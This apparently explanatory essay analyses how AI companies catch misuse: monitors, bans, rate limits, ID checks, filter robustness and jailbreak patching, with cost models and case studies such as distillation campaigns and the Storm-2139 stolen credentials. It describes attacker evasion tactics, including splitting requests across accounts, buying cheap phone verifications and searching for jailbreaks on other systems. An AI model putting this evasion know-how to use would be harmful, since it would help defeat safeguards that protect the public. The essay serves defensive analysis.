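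Two features of Redwood Research's design help catch attackers who reuse a bypass. Random paraphrasing and omission make the monitor slightly different each time, so repeated queries behave more like independent draws. Reviewers also read some queries chosen at random, or at least a few from every user, and a bypass can't change the odds of a random pick. If reviewers read three random queries from an account and half of its traffic is harmful, they have an 87.5% chance of seeing at least one harmful query. If a tenth is harmful, the chance drops to 27%.

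A company's best opportunity to catch an attacker usually comes earlier, during the many failed attempts of the search phase. The universal jailbreak in the earlier example took 5,000 queries to find. Even if only one search query in 1,000 led to a ban, the attacker would have about a 0.7% chance of finishing the search on a single account. If 5% of queries led to a ban, an account would last 20 queries on average, and the search would use up about 250 accounts. A ban at this stage also stops the attacker before the model has given any real help.

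This does little against someone who starts from a public technique or gets one from a friend. The proposal therefore includes a system that reads jailbreak forums, tests what people post there and, once a person approves, adds it to the classifiers' training data. The company might also search recent queries for anything similar. If it has kept the queries, it could then ban someone in April for a bypass that nobody noticed in March.

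### Reviewers, delays and privacy

The 5% detection rate in the example comes with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of harmless queries that the monitors send to reviewers. On a service that handles 10 million queries a day, that means about 10,000 daily reviews. At five minutes each, they take about 833 hours, a full working day for roughly 100 people. If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, the reviews cost about $42,000 a day, or less than half a cent per query. Finding 100 people who can tell a legitimate virology question from a dangerous one is probably harder than paying them. A separate endpoint helps because it would get only a small part of those 10 million queries.

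Reviewers would also see very few real cases. An attacker who sends 100 harmful queries over a month produces about five flags, and in the same month the reviewers read 300,000 harmless exchanges. People who do this all day will miss things. The p in the formula is therefore the chance that a monitor flags a query multiplied by the chance that the reviewer recognizes the problem. If reviewers miss half of the real cases, p falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of catching the attacker falls from 99.4% to 92%, so about 13 times as many attackers escape.

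Slow reviews are a different problem, because a ban has to come before the hundredth query to stop the project. If the attacker sends ten queries a day and a review takes three days, only flags on the first 70 queries lead to a ban in time, which still gives a 97% chance of stopping the project. If the attacker sends all 100 in one afternoon, the company finds out who did it only after the project is finished. Rate limits are therefore useful even when they don't make an attack more expensive, because they make the project take longer and give reviewers time.

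Redwood Research also suggests pausing users who have many queries waiting for review. Alternatively, the company could automatically refuse more suspicious queries than it has the capacity to review, or send them to a weaker model. For example, it might review the most suspicious 0.2% of queries and refuse the most suspicious 2%. But attackers can learn from instant refusals what the monitors flag, which helps them search for queries that get through.

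Current monitors don't seem to be very good at flagging misuse at the right time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. A monitor got credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. On tasks where a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, the monitors they propose distinguished harmful transcripts from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But all the monitors were poor at flagging these tasks at the right moment. When flags are used to ban users, flagging too early may be worse than flagging too late,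 because a reviewer can't yet confirm that the user has done anything wrong.

Catching attackers over many queries requires the company to read and store what users write. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that privacy concerns might keep a company from using their plan on its main service. They would redact some personal information, but they mostly think companies should tell users that queries to powerful models aren't private, much like emails to a contractor.

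Business customers have resisted this. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5 so that it could study and fix jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". The rule changed the terms for organizations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. Anthropic later announced a compromise, due to start in the fall of 2026. TechRadar reports that the compromise keeps relevant activity data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, and that Anthropic still argues that catching some attacks requires correlating behavior across sessions, users and accounts.

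### Harm in very few queries

The argument weakens if an attacker needs only a few answers. In a footnote, Redwood Research considers whether a model might give a really good high-level idea or point to exactly the right source within 1 to 30 queries. Redwood doubts that this would help a bioterrorist much, but says it may be a crux. If the company has a 5% chance of detecting each query, it catches only 40% of attackers who need ten queries. To catch 99% of them, it would need about a 37% chance of detecting each query. If an attacker needs only one query, the company would need a 99% chance of detecting it, which again requires robust filters.

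More capable models probably reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, because they can do more of the work in each answer. With agents, a single user instruction can lead to many steps, and a monitor can check each one. In one of Pramod and colleagues' examples, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and emails out the stolen data at message 68. So for agents it makes more sense for n to count harmful steps than user queries. A monitor doesn't get these repeated chances when the harm comes from a single piece of advice.

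### Monitors with a memory

The discussion so far has assumed that monitors judge one exchange at a time. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) describes an automated attack that cost only about $330 against Anthropic's classifiers and $210 against OpenAI's. It needed 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively, on accounts exempt from bans. If one query in 1,000 had led to a ban, the attacker would have lost about 660 accounts against Anthropic's classifiers. UK AISI concluded that defenses that look at single interactions will struggle to stop such attacks, and recommended batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, including those from different accounts.

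Account-level monitoring mainly helps when no single query looks harmful. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a set of biology and cybersecurity questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models can't answer, then tested whether detectors could spot attackers who split the questions up. An off-the-shelf detector that read one prompt at a time had an AUC of 0.60, not much better than guessing. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76.

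They then gave the detector a memory of each user's 30 most suspicious prompts. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for the small trained detector and from 0.71 to 0.86 for a larger model, which was presumably better at relating the prompts to each other. False positives still increased a lot when harmful queries were a small part of a user's traffic.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) found a larger benefit from combining a user's sessions. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, while two that combined them caught 72% and 75%. The better one keeps a list of the components a user has obtained so far, such as a fake login page, and compares it with what experts say a given attack requires, so it can only find attacks that somebody has thought of in advance.

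It is hard to decide what a detector should remember across sessions. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a detector that read the full log of all sessions did badly once an attacker adapted the wording, and so did one that judged sessions separately. A detector with a short, ranked memory still did well. But a short memory can fill up with the wrong things: in one of Isak and Dressman's stress tests, recall for a detector of this type fell from 59% to 43%.

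High precision in these tests can also be misleading. The detector that caught 72% of attacks was right in 94.5% of the cases it flagged. If half of the test cases were attacks, it flagged about 4% of innocent users. At that rate, it would flag about 420 innocent people in a population of 10,000 users with one attacker.

These account-level results all assume that the attacker stays on one account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped this assumption. Their monitor groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive, and when a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the most worrying examples together. About 99% of traffic sees almost no extra delay. They mixed cyberattacks spread over many accounts into harmless traffic and compared this monitor with an ordinary one:

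| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The advantage is real but not huge, and a deployed service might have a million harmless conversations for each attack. The false positive rates are also far above the 0.1% in Redwood's example. At 1.47%, a service with 10 million conversations a day would wrongly refuse about 147,000 of them, and it would need about 1,500 reviewers to spend five minutes on each.

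The more encouraging result came from a two-month test in which six red-teamers attacked the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. Brown and colleagues had designed it for attacks split across accounts, but it also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because the red-teamers kept reusing variants of the same attack after they switched accounts. This is good evidence for concentrating on the search phase, since a monitor that compares accounts can recognize the attempts even when a new account has a clean history. The monitor did not stop everyone, and an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the tasks can still partly succeed.

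Detection can depend heavily on the attacker's share of traffic. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines a different kind of misuse, in which campaigns use many accounts to copy a model's abilities. Monitoring across accounts caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%, while monitoring accounts one by one caught essentially none. But the 50 colluding accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in each of those tests. When colluding accounts made up 2.5% or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 would be 0.05%.

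Khilar also found that harmless groups can look like a campaign. When a few accounts ran a standard set of test questions, as a customer comparing models might, they set off the monitor in about 80% of weeks. The method did better as a follow-up to other evidence. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found nearly all the rest, though the thresholds were chosen in hindsight and the size of the campaign was known. So a company that catches a few accounts through payment records or a human investigation could use the queries to look for the others.

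*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives a theoretical limit on monitors that see only requests. If a company can't link an attacker's identities and the attacker can keep retrying, such a monitor can't protect reliably while rarely blocking legitimate requests. The company therefore needs a way to link accounts or to make new ones expensive.

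## The cost of replacing a banned account

Redwood Research's 99.4% catch rate describes an attacker who has only one account. Someone who can open another after each ban just carries on, and the bans become an expense. If each of n queries has probability p of getting the current account banned, the expected number of accounts used up is

accounts used up = n × p

An attacker who sends 100 queries, each with a 5% chance of a ban, will need five replacement accounts on average. At $5 each, these cost $25, which would stop almost nobody. If every account requires a different verified identity, the attacker can use their own for the first account but needs five other people to lend theirs for the replacements, and any of those people could go to the police.

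The number of bans varies a lot around this average. Three people who can each pass an identity check once can finish 100 queries only if the company bans no more than two accounts, which has about a 12% chance of happening. With six people the chance is 62%, and with ten it is 97%.

Bans add p × A to the average cost of a query, where p is the chance that a query gets the account banned and A is the price of a new account. If p is 5% and A is $5, that adds 25 cents, compared with the 2 cents a query cost in the earlier jailbreak example. Doubling either p or A doubles the added cost. But p can't go above 100% and gets harder to raise, while a company can raise A from ten cents to several dollars by changing what it asks for at sign-up.

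The formula also assumes that each new account starts with a clean record. If the company recognizes a returning attacker, the next account won't last as long, and the attacker will need more than five accounts. An attacker who learns from each ban what to avoid will need fewer.

### What a rate limit adds

A rate limit determines how long a project takes:

days needed = queries ÷ (daily limit per account × number of accounts)

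With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, the 5,040-query project from the earlier example takes about 50 days on one account and five days on ten. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers, which used 660,000 queries, would take 18 years on one account and about a week on a thousand.

A rate limit slows a single user a great deal, but a large operation can avoid this by getting more accounts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about attackers who query a model to copy it. The number of queries such an attacker can make depends on money, quotas and rate limits, and also on the attacker's ability to get round those limits.

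An attacker needs enough accounts to stay under the rate limit, plus replacements for those that are banned. At a limit of 100 queries per account per day, sending 660,000 queries in a week takes about 943 accounts running at once. At one ban per 1,000 queries, the attacker also needs about 660 replacements, for a total of roughly 1,600 accounts. Cutting the limit to 10 queries a day raises the total to about 10,100, but it would also restrict many ordinary users.

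### What fake accounts sell for

Whether 1,600 accounts is a lot depends on the price of each one. The best measurements come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what sellers charge to get a new account past the text-message check most platforms use at sign-up. The study behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

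The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these average prices for the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification | Cost of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $7,888 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $5,184 |
| United States | $0.26 | $416 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $160 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $128 |

Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told reporters that the costs were "absolutely trivial", according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). His description seems right for most countries. UK AISI's attack cost about $330 in queries, so buying the accounts at the US price would roughly double the total cost. At the Japanese price, the accounts would cost about 24 times as much as the queries.

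The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. An identity check by the phone company therefore makes fake accounts more expensive on every platform that asks for a local number. A platform that accepts numbers from anywhere doesn't get this benefit, because the attacker can buy in the cheapest country. Verifications for WhatsApp and Telegram averaged $1.02 and $0.89, compared with $0.10 for Instagram. The gap may be partly because users of the two messaging apps can see which country a number comes from, so a buyer often needs a local one. Chat model accounts don't show a phone number to other users, so an attacker doesn't need a local number for that reason.

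Many of the verifications on sale don't work. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. Counting failed attempts, a $0.26 verification costs about $1.24 per working account at the lower rate and $0.29 at the higher one. A platform that gets better at rejecting suspicious numbers can make accounts about four times as expensive without asking honest users for anything more.

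Governments can also reduce the supply of phone numbers. After Russia banned registrations on behalf of third parties, sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025, but they still sold numbers from other countries. In April 2025, the UK passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards behind much of this trade.

These averages are only a rough guide to the cost of chat model accounts. Cambridge's published prices are for social media, messaging and shopping platforms, and they cover one step of signing up. An attacker who needs a paid account must also get past the payment check.

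### Stronger checks and who bears them

| Check | What the attacker needs for each new account | Burden on honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | A verification, usually for well under $1 | Small, except for people without a number of their own |
| Payment | Another working card | Shuts out people who have no card, and makes free access impossible |
| Government ID and selfie | Another person's help, or a forgery that passes | Loss of privacy, delay, and exclusion of people without accepted documents |
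| Vetted access | A credible institution and purpose, or someone else's login | An application and a wait, with poor prospects for people who work alone |

A payment check probably does more to reveal links between accounts than to raise their cost. Operators of large account networks often pay with fake or stolen cards, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In a campaign that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, however, shared payment methods helped show that many accounts were connected.

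Government ID adds much more to the price, provided that one document can't verify an unlimited number of accounts. OpenAI introduced such a check in April 2025 for organizations that want its advanced models through the programming interface. It restricts how many organizations each ID can verify, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports. Without that restriction, one willing person could supply a hundred accounts. OpenAI also occasionally asks individual users for government ID and allows no exceptions, according to its help page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

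Anthropic uses ID checks more selectively. It began asking some Claude users for government ID in April 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). By September, it could require ID when its systems detected signs of abuse, such as the resale of access or use from an unsupported country. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check.

The two approaches raise different parts of the attacker's cost. Checking everyone's ID at sign-up raises A, the price of an account. Checking ID only after a warning sign mostly raises p, because an attacker who can't pass will abandon the account and open another at the old price. An ID check also harms a wrongly flagged user much less than a ban does, so the company can act on weaker evidence. If 2% of a million honest users are flagged, 20,000 people have to show ID instead of a million.

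The burden on those 20,000 is real. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie. It says it can look at the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't train models on them. This keeps the images off Anthropic's systems but puts many people's documents in one place. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has flagged this concentration of identity data with vendors as a systemic concern.

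Some honest users also fail ID verification, though the two complaints described here can't show how common this is. On OpenAI's developer forum, ryanlldridge described submitting a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical document. OpenAI rejected it, and the organization then couldn't apply again. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* is a longtime customer's complaint that the outside checker accepted the ID but OpenAI still refused access without giving a reason.

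Anthropic gives users several attempts at identity verification, since most failures come from things like poor lighting. Retries help honest users, but they also help forgers. A forgery with a 10% chance of passing on each independent try has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five. A sensible compromise might be to allow retries for a blurry photo but not for a document that looks altered.

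With vetted access, the company checks why someone wants the model as well as who they are. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities is through programs for trusted users, because a classifier can't reliably identify a researcher's intent.

Special programs need stricter vetting than ordinary sign-ups, because a fake account obtained through a weakly vetted program can be cheaper than one from the normal sign-up page. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that fraudsters most often set up accounts through the company's education, security research and start-up programs. Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three.

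### Networks with thousands of accounts

The largest known test of account bans comes from illicit distillation, in which a developer secretly queries a rival's model on a huge scale and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account.

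A single network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and replaced the ones that Anthropic banned. The expected-accounts formula applies quite literally to such a network, for which bans are a running business cost.

Anthropic's September report covers more campaigns and gives enough detail to work out how hard each account was working:

| Developer | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
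|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |

A limit of 100 exchanges a day would not have affected the average Moonshot or Xiaomi account. Slowing Moonshot down would have required a limit below six a day, which would make the service useless to most paying customers. The 100-exchange limit would have forced Zhipu to use about 770 accounts and Alibaba about 30,000. At $5 each, 30,000 accounts cost $150,000, a minor expense for a company of Alibaba's size.

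Bans didn't stop Alibaba either. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July. Even at one cent each, those exchanges would cost about $1.5 million, while replacing 5,000 accounts at $5 each would cost $25,000. For an attacker like this, p × A is much smaller than the price of the queries.

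All of these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, provides some support. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The conclusion here depends more on the order of magnitude than on the exact counts, so an error of a factor of two wouldn't change it.

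The developers mostly bought access to account networks from resellers instead of building their own. Smaller customers can do the same, so these cases are relevant even to criminals without a large technology company's budget. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic found another account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

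Resale lowers the cost of an account for each customer because several customers share it. Sharing also weakens account-level monitoring, which assumes that an account's history belongs to one person. If 20 customers share an account and one of them is dangerous, the activity of the other 19 makes that customer's misuse harder to detect. If the company bans the account, the dangerous customer loses only a twentieth of its price, and the reseller provides a new account.

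In response, Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious traffic to an organization and then act against everything that organization uses, instead of treating the accounts one at a time. If this works, one detection removes thousands of the attacker's accounts instead of one. The attacker's spare pools limit the benefit, as Alibaba's did.

A filter seems to have worked best against Zhipu. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable, gave up after the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to other models because it judged their safeguards weaker. Zhipu could replace its accounts, but every new account faced the same filter.

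### When somebody else pays for the account

An attacker who steals a customer's login doesn't have to open an account. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that members of a group it calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to get into the Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft's cloud version of OpenAI's models. According to the complaint, they produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented, and sold access to other people.

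Microsoft already had most of the checks described above. It restricted the service to customers who met its eligibility criteria, required accurate names and contact details, and ran content filters and abuse monitoring. But an attacker who uses a stolen credential benefits from all the vetting that its owner passed. The price of a new account, A, falls to the cost of stealing or buying a credential. Because Azure charges most customers by use, the victim also pays for the attacker's queries.

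Stolen credentials also make bans more awkward. If Microsoft closes the account, it punishes an innocent customer, and the thief moves on to the next credential. Cancelling the stolen credential and issuing a new one is less disruptive, but someone has to notice the theft first. In a case from Anthropic's September report, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks. The best warning is probably a sudden change in a customer's usage, and the customer has good reason to help look for it because the charges appear on its bill.

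Microsoft lets some approved customers relax the content filters or the abuse monitoring, so a thief who gets into one of those accounts may face weaker defenses than an ordinary user does. A company that gives vetted customers this kind of access should probably require stricter login security from them than from other customers.

Microsoft responded by suing ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court order let it seize a website that the group depended on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

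A seized website and a lost alias are harder to replace than an account, and losing your anonymity is permanent. Microsoft reports in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* that members of the network speculated about who the unnamed defendants were and blamed each other, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft calls this a powerful deterrent. The emails are decent evidence that the lawsuit frightened people, but they don't show how many stopped. A US judgment may also have little effect on a defendant in Iran.

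### Banning a scammer and reporting a threat

The price of a replacement account deters profitable crime only if it is large relative to the proceeds. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a network, probably based around Poipet in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. The scammers' messages suggest that they contacted hundreds of people and that some victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI couldn't confirm the losses. At $5 an account, $2,000 taken from one victim would pay for 400 replacements.

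OpenAI banned the accounts and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return. It didn't say what those steps were, how many accounts it had banned, or whether anyone came back. The cooperation between companies may be more promising. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp, then shared what it found with other companies and the authorities. A scammer who loses a ChatGPT account, several WhatsApp accounts and a set of fake dating profiles in the same week also loses contact with victims, which is worth far more than the accounts.

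Some banned users are a danger to others whether or not they get another account. On February 10, 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether to tell the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold, so OpenAI closed the account without referring it to the police.

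The attacker had a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, including those banned over violence, but the company found this account only after police released the attacker's name. CP24 (2026) reported that OpenAI then gave the account to law enforcement. O'Leary promised to improve detection of repeat offenders and prioritize the most dangerous ones.

A stricter sign-up check might have prevented the second account, but it would not have told anyone in Tumbler Ridge about the first. A user can get around a ban by opening another account, but that doesn't undo a referral, which gives the police a chance to look into the person. A ban can even leave the company knowing less about the user than before, because it loses the history that made them look dangerous if it fails to recognize their next account.

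How much ChatGPT contributed to the attack is still unclear. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were the attacker's conversations with the chatbot in September, without disclosing its sources.

Companies can't refer every banned user to the police. Anthropic bans about 7,900 accounts a day, mostly for reasons that wouldn't concern the police, and each mistaken referral exposes an innocent person's private conversations. The threshold therefore has to be high, but OpenAI's original threshold required signs of imminent planning that a person might never type into a chatbot. Its newer criteria allow a referral even when the user doesn't mention a target, a method or a date. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

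She also wrote that work on the new criteria had begun several months before her letter of February 26. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before the attack, reviewing older bans under the new criteria might have led OpenAI to refer this case to the police in time. Reviewing old cases whenever the threshold changes would take fairly little work if the company started with the accounts it had already considered referring.

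## Robust filters and account enforcement compared in one budget

Bans cost an attacker money only when the safeguards flag enough queries to trigger them, and the number of flags depends on the filters. One sum can therefore cover both:

total = H × w + Q × c + (F ÷ B) × A

H is the number of skilled hours spent searching for a jailbreak, and w is the hourly wage. Q is the number of queries, and c is the price per query. F is the number of queries the safeguards flag, B is the number of flags that leads to a ban, and A is the cost of a new account. The sum leaves out the risk of prosecution. The inputs below are illustrative, although the query price in the first example is about what UK AISI paid in its automated attack.

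Suppose an automated search takes 500,000 queries at $0.0005 each, or $250 in total. The safeguards flag half of them, the company bans an account after 50 flags, and a new account costs $5. The search then uses up 250,000 ÷ 50 = 5,000 accounts, which cost $25,000, or 99% of the budget.

A skilled person working by hand might need only 2,000 queries and 40 hours. At $50 an hour, that time costs $2,000, or about 95% of the budget. The queries cost $1, and at the same flag rate the person loses 20 accounts, which cost $100.

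| Inputs | Automated search | Skilled person |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $25,250 | $2,101 |
| Accounts cost 10 cents | $750 | $2,003 |
| A ban takes 500 flags | $2,750 | $2,011 |
| No bans | $250 | $2,001 |
| Better filter | $75,500 | $4,302 |
| Better filter, no bans | $500 | $4,002 |

The better filter doubles the queries and hours that a search takes, and flags 75% of the queries instead of 50%.

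The automated search is cheaper than the skilled person when an account costs 10 cents, and the two cost the same when an account costs about 35 cents. Above that price, an attacker who can choose will use the skilled person, so making accounts more expensive mostly raises the cost of a method the attacker has already given up. Raising the account price from $5 to $50 increases the cost of the automated search to about $250,000, but the cost of using the skilled person to only $3,001.

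The switching point depends on the wage. At the $200 an hour assumed earlier for expert testers, it rises to about $1.56 an account. For attackers who can't hire anyone with the skill, the price of accounts still matters.

### Why filters and bans work better together

The better filter adds $250 to the cost of the automated search without bans and $50,250 with them. The attacker has to send twice as many queries, and each is one and a half times as likely to produce a flag, so the number of lost accounts triples. A company that blocks harmful requests but never counts the blocks on each account gives up nearly all of this benefit.

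The skilled person hardly notices the combination. The better filter adds $2,001 to that budget without bans and $2,201 with them.

Filters also affect how soon a company can ban someone without losing honest customers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Anthropic's filters that refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, a typical honest user would collect 50 flags only after about 100,000 queries, but a toxicologist who sets off the filter with 5% of her questions would reach 50 after about 1,000. If a more accurate filter flags her less often, the company can lower the number of flags per ban without losing her as a customer, and halving that number doubles the accounts an attacker loses.

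Cunningham and colleagues compared four generations of filters by having people attack them. They counted a vulnerability as serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Filter system | Queries per serious vulnerability | Computing cost relative to the first system | Ordinary queries refused |
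|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for inputs and outputs | 53,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 113,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one for suspicious exchanges | 114,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| The same, using the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

At the ban rate and account price in the first example, an attacker would use up about $2,700 worth of accounts for each serious vulnerability found in the oldest system and $9,900 worth in the newest.

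The last figure in the query column is uncertain because it comes from a single vulnerability. If the newest system were no better than the oldest, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in the same number of queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The drop in compute use is much more certain, and it weakens an old argument for relying on enforcement, that strong filters took too much compute to run on every query.

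### When the search happens on another system

Enforcement adds little if the attacker searches for jailbreaks where the company can't see. Suppose the attacker finds one on another system and needs only 500 queries to get it working on the target. At the same flag rate, the attacker uses up five accounts and spends $25 instead of $25,000. The target company never sees the hundreds of thousands of failed attempts that would have exposed the attacker.

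Whether the jailbreak still works after the move depends on the target's filters. Timm and colleagues found that some components of their jailbreaks were effective on many models, while others varied by model and subject. The red-teamer hadn't tuned the 500 expert candidates to any particular model. Most were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but none was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who had done the whole search on Grok would have had no universal jailbreak ready to use on either. This is good evidence that robustness is valuable here, but only against fixed prompts that the attacker doesn't adapt to the new target.

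### One search, many users

Finding a jailbreak is a fixed cost, since someone pays it once however many people use the result. The accounts and time spent using it are repeated costs, which each user pays again:

cost per user = cost of the search ÷ number of users + cost of use

If a universal jailbreak costs $25,000 to find and 1,000 people split the cost equally, each pays $25. If each person also needs five replacement accounts at $5, as in the earlier example, that adds another $25. Doubling the cost of the search would then add $25 per person, as would doubling the price of an account. For a lone attacker, doubling the cost of the search would add $25,000, while doubling the price of an account would still add $25.

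The first example leaves out another fixed cost, the software for automated searches. If it takes 200 hours to write at $50 an hour, it adds $10,000 to the first jailbreak, which then costs $35,250, while the second costs $25,250. Anyone who gets the software from somebody else saves that $10,000.

Using a shared jailbreak can also take skill. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, only four people got answers to all eight test questions about chemical weapons, according to the company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). They took 50 hours on average. Even those who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours to get the last one. At $50 an hour, three hours per question would add $6,000 to a project with 40 questions, far more than a $25 share of the search cost.

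These testers also got feedback from an automated grader on how good their answers were, which a real attacker wouldn't have. But reusing a jailbreak seems much easier on weakly defended models, since FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 worked on most requests without adjustment.

### How quickly companies can patch

Patching limits how long the finder and everyone else can use a jailbreak. A jailbreak that costs $25,000 to find and works for 100 days costs $250 a day. If the company patches each jailbreak after five days, the cost rises to $5,000 a day, and a 60-day project needs 12 jailbreaks in a row. That would cost $300,000 if each search started from nothing. The true figure is probably lower, because later jailbreaks may be variations on earlier ones. An attacker who can ask everything within five days needs only one jailbreak, so patching works better when rate limits make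 the project take longer.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of relying on fast repairs instead of an unbeatable filter. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write about 1,000 variations on each kind, and retrained an input filter on the results. The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for further attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold for variants the filter hadn't seen. Generating more variations helped a lot, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

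The researchers made two choices that favor the defender. They assumed that the company can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they picked the new variants themselves, whereas a real attacker would design variants to evade the retrained filter.

Anthropic ran a more realistic version in 2025 with about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its classifiers. It trained a new classifier on variations of the earlier half of the prompts and tested it on the later half. The success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, so an attacker would need about 189 attempts per success instead of 9. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another one or two hours, but Anthropic said deployment could take days. It expected many fixes to take 1 to 10 days in total, and fixes for attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness to take weeks or months.

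On this basis, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five to ten. To meet that prediction if a new one appeared every 30 days, the company would have to fix each within three to six days, which is feasible for easy repairs but not for hard ones. Even if the prediction holds, a patient attacker could get 6 to 12 usable days in a two-month project.

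Under Anthropic's 2026 draft severity scale, a jailbreak can get a higher rating than its other scores would give it if it exploits a basic capability of the model and will therefore take a long time to patch. For the most severe class, Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

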